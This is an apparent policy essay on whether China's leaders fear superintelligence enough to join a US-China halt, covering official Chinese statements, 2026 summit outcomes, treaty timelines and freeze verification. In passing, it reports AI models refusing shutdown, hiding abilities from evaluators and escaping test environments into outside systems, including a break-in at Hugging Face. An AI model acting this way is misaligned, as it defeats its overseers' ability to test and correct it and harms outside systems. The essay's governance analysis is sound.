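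## Do China's leaders fear superintelligence enough to agree?

Good inspections can show each government that the other is keeping an agreement, but they can't make either government want one. A halt or slowdown that excluded China would gain little time, so supporters of either need to explain what Chinese leaders fear.

### What advocates assume about China

In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues thought neither the Chinese nor the American government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, but they expected this to change once both understood the danger. They may be right, but a government that comes to believe in superintelligence also learns how powerful it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to race to build it once they understand what is at stake.

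The AI Futures Project assumes more in *AI 2040*, where Chinese leaders share American worries and, because their country is behind, welcome an agreement that enforces a tie. In July, Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a founding principle of the project's proposal, Plan A, is to let other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. That is a better offer for China than for the United States. He compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. But those governments had a common enemy, and the comparison holds only if Beijing comes to see uncontrolled AI as one. The project itself considers Plan A unlikely to happen.

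### Three motives, three agreements

Chinese leaders could want limits on AI for at least three reasons, and each supports a different kind of agreement.

A Chinese leader might fear that a Chinese laboratory could build an AI system that neither the laboratory nor the Communist Party can stop. That leader would have a reason to restrain Chinese companies whatever the United States does. They could accept MIRI's proposed halt and would want inspections to work in both countries.

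A Chinese leader might instead fear losing the race. A leader who expects superintelligence to obey its owner, and expects that owner to be American, mainly wants the Americans to stop. This is a reason to accept a tie of the kind Plan A offers, but only while China expects to lose. It is a weaker reason to accept MIRI's draft, which restricts chipmaking research and would therefore preserve China's present disadvantage.

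A third motive is domestic order. A leader who worries about deepfakes, fraud and unemployment wants strict rules for companies at home, and might also want a hotline and some cooperation with other countries against criminals and terrorists. These worries give that leader little reason to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

The same person can hold all three. What matters for a treaty is which one would prevail when they conflict.

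### Xi's own words

Xi Jinping's statements carry the most authority but are also the vaguest. In April 2025, he told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. He also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, and for an emphasis on applications. In July 2026, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that human wisdom and international consensus should guide AI (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*).

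Xi Jinping went a little further at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Earlier that day, Donald Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as continued opposition to guardrails.

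On that day, at least, Xi sounded more open to limits than the American leader. But "human control" fits all three motives. It could mean that no AI should escape its makers, that no foreign company should control the most powerful AI, or that the Party should control whatever AI does in China. Xi did not say what should happen when keeping control requires slowing AI development.

### What his officials fear

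Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a more specific list on 13 September 2026. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial site, gives his six risks in order:

1. hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts against China's political system
2. AI-assisted cyberattacks
3. spying and leaks of secrets
4. foreign monopolies and technology controls
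5. strain on social governance
6. the transformation of warfare

The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), from the business news group Caixin, connects the essay with the national security reforms in the current five-year plan.

Chen discussed Anthropic's Mythos model at the height of an American panic about rogue AI, but he worried that other countries could use it to hack China. Although a security minister can be expected to write about enemies, his article is still good evidence for the third motive and some evidence for the second.

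The next day, TC260, the national technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, took a different view in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the internet regulator guided the work. The framework's preface describes AI as already accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what people can foresee and control.

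TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems, which suggests that somebody on the committee follows alignment research closely. It asks for prompt measures against risks to human survival and for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. It also calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls as a supply chain risk.

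The framework is guidance rather than law. China's State Council included a comprehensive AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. So far, the legally binding parts of China's AI policy are those that protect domestic order. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and mostly concern content and data. They do not limit how capable a model may be.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

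The most striking Chinese text is an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

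Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the key phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

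The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. It follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, though 青原 introduces it as more alarming than those. The proposed remedies are much milder than the danger. 青原 wants governments to draw red lines, but to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. 青原 never suggests slowing development, and wants each country to remain free to choose its own form of regulation, which would be hard to reconcile with a single worldwide limit on training.

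The essay is harder to dismiss as diplomacy because it appeared in *Qiushi*, where the Party explains its thinking to its own officials in Chinese. TC260's framework, by contrast, comes with a complete English translation. But the essay was published three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when foreign analysts were certain to read it.

The essay and the framework share an almost identical sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which ends with AI "always under human control". Its first half repeats what Xi asked for in 2025, and its ending matches what he said in Washington. The three sources are therefore only partly independent, and their agreement shows how widely approved wording is repeated. The passages on self-improvement and human survival are more informative because they go beyond that wording.

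### What the two governments agreed in 2026

| Meeting | Announced result | Not agreed or not specified |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | Any limit on AI development |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | What the guardrails are and who would check them |

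*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from the Beijing security research centre Tsinghua CISS, confirms from the Chinese side that the leaders agreed in May to start talks. In CFR's *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, the former US ambassador linked the decision to fears that terrorists and criminals could use Mythos. In *When Guardrails Become the Stakes*, Esposito (2026) also identifies a shared interest in keeping dangerous models away from non-state groups, but is unsure whether verifiable treaties will follow. This kind of cooperation protects both states from others without requiring either to restrain itself.

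The September meeting produced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name is misleading. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers the risks and benefits of AI as a whole. Two months later, 青原 still used the term "artificial intelligence".

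Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. A hotline could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. Because this is useful to both sides whatever they believe about superintelligence, their agreement is weak evidence of what they believe.

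After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of the agreement, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military action on its own. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes, so the details come mainly from American accounts.

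None of the three meetings produced a published limit on training, research or chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University had already told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

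### What China is building

China's conduct at home suggests that its leaders strongly want AI, but there is much less sign that they are racing to build superintelligence. The government's main AI policy, "AI+", aims to put AI into manufacturing, science and public services. In 2025, the government set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese AI products had over 500 million users by June 2026, according to Chen's article.

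Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as useful to a huge number of industries. In Sheehan's view, Americans interpret every advance as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. He thinks China's leaders look at new evidence without assuming this.

Chinese spending fits both readings of what the leaders ultimately want, because a country that wants AI in every factory also needs chips and data centres. The state's third chip fund, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In 2025, Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI. These are large sums, but *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, puts the American Stargate project alone at $500 billion.

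Company founders have more ambitious goals than those in the policy documents. Thompson describes a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, committed himself to building AGI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously, but not yet anything far beyond it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American solutions to alignment, a plan that depends on such solutions existing.

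Some Chinese researchers also expect a slower route to human-level AI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that they often think it will need robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans tend to picture software improving itself. Qian thinks each side's forecast may reflect its own resources, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. Someone who expects the slower route has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control or to hurry.

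The most revealing thing Beijing does is let Chinese companies publish their model weights. China's best developers let anyone download their strongest models, and Moonshot did so again with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, seven weeks after the framework appeared. Beijing would hardly allow this if it expected such models to decide the balance of power, since the Pentagon can download them too. It also would not allow it if it feared losing control of them, because nobody can recall a published model. For now Beijing treats AI as an industry, though it may think differently about stronger models in future.

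### How Chinese analysts see a pause

Some Chinese scientists have supported firm limits for years. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and several colleagues joined Yoshua Bengio in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, has also covered superintelligence. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026), a staff commentator and the scientist Zeng Yi discuss why the world is paying attention to it.

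Policy analysts are more sceptical. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for leading laboratories to have a way to slow down together, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai replied with a critique, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They argue that nobody could verify a pause, because companies can train AI secretly in private data centres and thousands of smaller developers would escape it. They add that the technology would pass through several generations while governments negotiated. They conclude that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities.

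The verification argument is stronger for research than for large training runs, but the Fudan researchers' account of American motives may matter more. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and called for the slowdown three days later. Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Anthropic forbids the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but the researchers note that foreigners get no similar protection. They also cite reports that Anthropic engineers helped the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to treat the slowdown as a proposal from a rival's defence contractor.

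Suspicion of this kind is common, but it doesn't always lead to dismissal. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary in a Chinese business newspaper, finds it very odd that American companies warn of disaster and keep developing AI, but thinks that recent escapes from test environments have made loss of control a concrete problem. In 郑's view, these escapes justify a hotline, reports of serious incidents, and shared alignment research wherever the safety benefit clearly exceeds the risk of spreading dangerous abilities. 郑 doesn't think they justify pausing all research, and would let companies keep their weights and trade secrets.

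*失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡, 2026), a report in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the American debate over slowing down and concludes that neither ignoring safety nor focusing on it too much is advisable. *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (第一财经, 2026), a September editorial, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on the 22nd, after calling for a slower pace.

Chinese media can also print the case for slowing down. In 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), the French policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe says the race must slow and that the United States and China must agree on what not to do, because neither will slow down alone. China Youth Daily's website republished the interview. Censors evidently allow the idea, but this falls well short of official support.

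Some Chinese engineers share this distrust. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to surpass him at his own speciality within a year. He keeps working because he thinks other companies would build the same thing anyway. He wants advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone, and writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Many American researchers reason the same way about China.

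Export controls make all of this worse. Chen, 青原 and TC260 each list them as a danger, and 青原 blames them for the low trust that blocks cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published by Tsinghua's security centre, complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates American policy. China's leaders may therefore see a treaty that limits computing power as export controls they are being asked to agree to.

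### Would China welcome a tie?

If China is likely to lose a race to superintelligence, it should prefer that nobody wins. In the two-country game from earlier, with no risk of losing control, a country with a one-in-five chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.36 from an open race, compared with 0.7 from a mutual halt. The favourite's expected payoff from racing is 0.84. A large American lead would therefore give China a reason to agree to a halt but the United States a reason to refuse, unless American leaders see a substantial risk of losing control.

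China's leaders also have to believe they are losing. 周 writes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the American H200 chips they could legally buy because China was trying to develop its own, which he thought were probably many years behind. If China's government is turning down available chips to build up a domestic industry, it seems to be preparing for a long contest it hopes to win.

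A halt in which neither country wins the race to superintelligence would appeal more to Beijing if it also ended US export controls on chips. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A would let China own monitored AI chips. But many Americans who now favour slowing down, including Amodei, have wanted tighter chip controls, and they would have to give up the measure they trust most in return for a promise from China.

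Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would also slow China. If he is right, the United States could test China's response with only a moderate sacrifice, and could reassure people like Liu, who see American warnings as a way for the United States to stay ahead. But Chinese laboratories might keep going on their own, as Zhipu seems to intend.

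### Does it matter if Beijing isn't worried?

Many Americans see China's lack of worry as the main obstacle to an agreement. Thompson describes a common argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) concludes that somebody needs to make China "properly scared".

Xi might also agree to a ban without fearing superintelligence. If he wants useful AI in factories and hospitals and has no plan to build superintelligence, he would give up almost nothing by signing, much as a country with no space programme gives up little by promising not to put weapons in orbit. He might sign to please the Americans or to get chips. Frightening him could even make him want to build superintelligence, because the arguments that it is dangerous are also arguments that it would be powerful.

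A ban on superintelligence itself would probably be cheap for Beijing, but the limits that make it enforceable would not be. MIRI's draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A standard estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

6 × active parameters × tokens,

where active parameters are the weights the model uses at each step and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The table applies this to the three Chinese models that 周 describes, assuming 20 trillion tokens for each.

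| Model | Active parameters | Estimated training compute | Multiple of MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 |

On this assumption, the draft would bar China's leading developers from training another model like the ones they already have. Those models could stay in use, but a government that has built its industrial policy on ever better AI would be giving up a lot to prevent something it doesn't expect. Plan A would suit such a government better because it would let AI keep improving after a short pause.

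An indifferent government would also be a weak partner. It might sign but give inspectors as little access as possible, and it would have no strong reason to search for hidden chips. It could also change its mind if somebody found an easier route to superintelligence ten years into a halt, since leaders who had never feared the technology would have little reason not to pursue it.

So if China's leaders aren't worried about superintelligence, that would hinder a loose agreement less than Smith suggests. But it would be a bigger obstacle to MIRI's proposed halt than is implied by the argument that a ban would require little sacrifice.

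### What would tell the readings apart?

Statements are weak evidence of fear, because a government that was only being diplomatic would say much the same things as a frightened one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that fear of losing control would decide China's policy. If a frightened government would publish a warning like the one in *Qiushi* 95% of the time and an unfrightened one 80%, the warning raises that chance only to 23%. If Beijing instead stopped one of its own laboratories from working on self-improvement, which a frightened government would do 30% of the time and an unfrightened one 3%, the chance would rise to 71%.

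The most useful evidence is therefore conduct that would be costly for a government with different motives.

| What Beijing does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Restricts self-improvement research at home without asking for anything in return | Fear of losing control |
| Offers to accept limits and inspections if the United States ends chip controls | Fear of losing the race |
| Tightens rules on content and AI agents but leaves training alone | Concern for domestic order |
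| Gathers the best chips and researchers into one secret project | Racing to superintelligence |
| Repeats its warnings but keeps technical experts out of the talks | Diplomacy |

Some signs are ambiguous. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, Beijing might be worried about misuse, or it might have decided that the models were too valuable to share. To tell which, observers would have to see whether the companies kept training larger models. Even frightened leaders might offer to trade limits for chips because they wanted a good deal.

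The incident channel offers a way to test whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI, without a new agreement. A Chinese model will probably break into somebody else's systems eventually, as American models did in 2026. A government concerned mainly with its image would hide the break-in, but one that feared losing control would have a reason to tell Washington, because it would want to hear about the next American escape.

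Zhipu plans to build a "fully self-training" model, and TC260 has already written down why regulators should worry about one. If the company succeeds, they will have to decide whether to approve the model like any other chatbot or to stop and examine it first.

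## Could a treaty be in place in time?

Short timelines make a halt urgent but leave little time to arrange one. A government that expects superintelligence in two years has every reason to start negotiating, but may not finish in time. Expecting it in twenty years would allow for slower negotiations, though the government might then see no reason to begin them.

The deadline for a treaty also comes before superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research. If such AI would arrive a year before superintelligence, an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence in 2030 has to be working by 2029.

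### How long did earlier agreements take?

The table separates the round of talks that succeeded from the whole effort, which includes earlier rounds that failed.

| Agreement | Start of the whole effort | Successful round | Whole effort, up to signature | From signature to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | October 1958 | 3 weeks | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | December 1961 | 2 years 11 months | 6 years 7 months | 20 months |
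| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | November 1981 | 2 years 9 months | 6 years | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | May 2009 | 11 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | October 2003 | 21 months | 11 years 9 months | 6 months |

The whole effort to reach the Non-Proliferation Treaty starts with the UN resolution calling for such a treaty, and the successful round starts with the first American draft in 1965.

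The median successful round took 21 months, and the median effort took six years. Much of the difference was time spent waiting for leaders who wanted an agreement. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 and came back in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The Iran talks began to succeed only after Iranians elected a new president in 2013.

The test ban is the most encouraging case for reaching a treaty quickly, but negotiators saved time by narrowing it. In early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. That summer they excluded underground tests, the part of the ban that needed inspectors, and agreed on the rest within three weeks. An AI halt would need inspectors living at hundreds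 of sites, so negotiators could not save time in the same way unless they settled for a much narrower agreement.

New START was quick because it renewed an arrangement that American and Russian officials already knew well. The original START talks had taken nine years. An AI halt has no predecessor, and China has never accepted a negotiated limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. The table also leaves out the failures, such as the complete ban on nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect.

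Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the infrastructure and trust behind agreements like the INF Treaty took decades to build, and add, "We don't have that long."

### A calendar for a halt

The calendar below assumes that talks begin in January 2027. This is optimistic, because the American and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to a general dialogue on AI.

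In the fast case, the talks take a year, about as long as New START's, and both governments apply the agreement as soon as they sign it. The Iran deal shows how this can work. It was a political commitment, not a treaty, so President Obama did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That also made it easy to abandon, and his successor left it in 2018. In the slow case, the agreement takes effect after six and a half years, as the INF Treaty did.

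The next step is to find the chips. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. This schedule assumes that governments have already tracked the large clusters, trained inspectors and prepared buildings for relocated chips. The estimates discussed earlier for monitoring equipment range from one to seven years.

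| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement takes effect | January 2028 | July 2033 |
| Inspectors monitor clusters above 100 chips | April 2028 | October 2033 |
| Equipment is ready, if work on it starts with the talks | January 2028 | January 2034 |
| Equipment is ready, if work on it waits for the agreement | January 2029 | July 2040 |

If engineers start work on the equipment when the talks begin, the whole process takes about 15 months in the fast case and seven years in the slow one. If they wait for the agreement, the slow case takes six and a half years longer. A strict shutdown would not have to wait for the equipment.

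Suppose every duration between 15 months and seven years is equally likely, and the agreement must be working a year before superintelligence would arrive. The next table gives the chance of meeting that deadline.

| Superintelligence would arrive in | Latest start, fast case | Latest start, slow case | Chance if talks begin in January 2027 | Chance if they begin in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
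| Mid-2028 | April 2026 | July 2020 | 0% | 0% |
| Mid-2030 | April 2028 | July 2022 | 22% | 4% |
| Mid-2033 | April 2031 | July 2025 | 74% | 57% |
| Mid-2040 | April 2038 | July 2032 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages depend on an invented spread of durations, but the pattern would be similar under other reasonable choices. A year's delay lowers the chance of having a treaty in time by about 17 percentage points if superintelligence would arrive in 2030 or 2033, and has no effect if it would arrive in 2028 or 2040. The forecast therefore supports starting ordinary negotiations at once mainly because superintelligence might arrive between 2028 and 2040. Someone who is sure it will arrive in 2028 should pursue something faster instead of an ordinary treaty.

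Hardly anyone is sure of a single date, though. A person who considers all four equally likely would put the chance of success at 49% if talks began in January 2027 and at 40% if they began a year later. For that person, the uncertainty is a good reason to start now, even though a treaty would come too late in the worst case.

### Can governments build up to a halt in stages?

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and start research on verification. In the second, their officials open secure channels, confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them, and give notice of major training runs.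 In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways of checking chips. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the last two, the work needed to make superintelligence safe is followed by its careful development.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September and their November understanding on military decisions resemble parts of the first two stages. Exchanging data centre locations and giving advance notice of training runs would do much more to prepare for a halt, but the two governments have announced neither.

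The path has no dates. If the first three stages each took a year, starting in January 2027, the agreement would take effect in January 2030. Given the one-year margin, that would be too late if superintelligence arrived in mid-2030, but comfortably early if it arrived in 2033. Taking the stages strictly in order is therefore a poor plan for anyone with short timelines.

However, the stages can overlap. Engineers can build and test monitoring devices before diplomats agree on anything, and governments can start tracking chips on their own territory. Scher and colleagues list both among the measures that governments could begin today. In the slow case, early work on equipment saves more time than the whole negotiation takes, and it doesn't require China's consent. This is the strongest argument for the early stages. A working monitoring device is useful whether or not joint declarations build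 trust.

Small steps could also replace larger ones. Leaders who have a hotline and a declaration can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem. The 1963 test ban had something of this effect. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades.

### Could they freeze first and verify later?

A faster option is an interim freeze, in which governments would immediately stop large training runs, perhaps for six months or a year, and work out permanent rules and full verification in the meantime. The obvious objection is that this would depend on trust between governments that trust each other very little.

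Nuclear history includes one freeze of each kind. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, with no agreed inspections. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Within two months it had exploded the most powerful bomb ever built. Under an interim deal reached in November 2013, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and let inspectors into its main enrichment plants every day. That freeze took effect within two months and held until the final deal replaced it in January 2016.

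An AI freeze could resemble either, depending on whether inspectors were at the largest data centres from the first day. If China cheated during a one-year freeze by training in its main data centres with nobody watching, it would gain a full year, which is more than the American lead on any of the estimates given earlier. If inspectors had shut those data centres down and China had only hidden chips, with a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power, the rule of thumb from Plan A implies that it would progress about one-eleventh as fast and gain roughly five weeks. The same calculation applies to American cheating.

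So the objection is decisive against a freeze with no inspections but fairly weak against one with inspections at the big sites, since governments already know where most of them are. Hidden chips are a serious problem for a permanent halt, but they would matter much less over a single year.

A remaining difficulty is that shutting down every large data centre would cut off AI services that hundreds of millions of people use. Governments could make a freeze more tolerable by switching off the clusters that companies reserve for training and cutting the fast connections in the rest. This would leave some room for cheating, but far less than a promise alone would.

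A freeze on training would not stop research. If algorithms kept improving at their recent pace, then after a one-year freeze developers could train a much stronger model on the same chips. A freeze would therefore work well for gaining a year of negotiating time but poorly for gaining ten.

The negotiations with Iran also had advantages that negotiations over AI would now lack. International inspectors had worked in Iran for a decade and knew the plants, and Iran wanted relief from sanctions. No agency has inspectors trained to check AI data centres. Creating such an agency before a crisis would shorten the preparation for a freeze more than any agreement on wording.

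### Does it help to have the text ready?

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement will not happen immediately, but they think it is essential to have measures prepared for when world leaders are ready to act.

The limited test ban supports the case for drafting a treaty before a crisis. The United States and Britain proposed a draft in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, and negotiators worked from it the following summer. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments agreed within five months on a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents. They could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. But reporting an accident is a much smaller commitment than giving up a technology, so the convention is weak evidence of how quickly governments would accept a halt.

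MIRI's draft treaty would save less time than its length suggests, because it repeatedly leaves the technical details to annexes that nobody has written. The annexes would have to define an AI chip and a chip factory, and describe how inspectors monitor both and how owners destroy old chips. Arms control negotiators spend much of their time on details like these. Writing the annexes now, with engineers who have tested the equipment, would be more useful than another draft of the main articles.

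The plan also depends on a crisis that is frightening enough to change policy but leaves time to respond. Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about ten weeks, company leaders and several heads of government were calling for restraint, but no government ordered a halt. This shows that alarm can spread among AI developers long before it changes American policy. A worse incident might still change policy, since this break-in, which Hugging Face contained by itself, was a much smaller shock than the missile crisis.

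### Who wants a halt, and who wants the option?

Most of the support that gathered in 2026 was for having the option to slow down, not for using it. In the clearest example, Anthropic's June statement, Favaro and Clark write that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause. They "expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify that they had. They also want the terms of any pause to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark had put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Even in the fast case above, the agreement would be working only eight months before the end of 2028.

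On 28 July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

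The signatories are influential but make up a minority of staff at each company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a tally of 1,095 signatures that put the share at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory. The employee totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers must be higher.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the people who signed, told Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that "they don't want a pause." They want the ability to pause later, with a third party to check that everyone does. Some go further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

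Mowshowitz thinks the statement's caution was deliberate and wise because it let people who disagree about the danger sign together. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement understates the danger. He compares the signatories to engineers who know a bridge may well collapse but begin their joint statement by praising the commutes it could provide. Both may be right, since wording mild enough for a thousand employees to sign is unlikely to persuade a president to give up a technological lead. But the statement asks for the monitoring equipment and inspectors that take longest to prepare, so support for the option helps a treaty more than the mild wording suggests, as long as somebody pays for the work.

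In September, the company leaders called for slowing down now instead of merely preparing to. After Amodei's essay on the 12th, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed that development should slow, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that nine hours passed between the first endorsement and the last. None of the four leaders proposed stopping, so AI would still advance under their proposals, but more slowly.

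The calls at the United Nations later that month were vaguer. The Future of Life Institute lists them in Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Led by Finland and Norway, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Aguirre welcomed all this but wanted every country to immediately halt the most dangerous work, above all work on AI systems that improve themselves. Finland and Norway have no leading AI developers to restrain, so they gave up little by making the declaration. It could still matter later, because a treaty led by the United States and China would need many other countries to join.

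The most direct support for a ban came from the American left. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

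A treaty would need a domestic law to enforce it. Congress passed one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998. The Sanders bill could be a starting point, though its ban is permanent and MIRI would allow superintelligence once people could build it safely.

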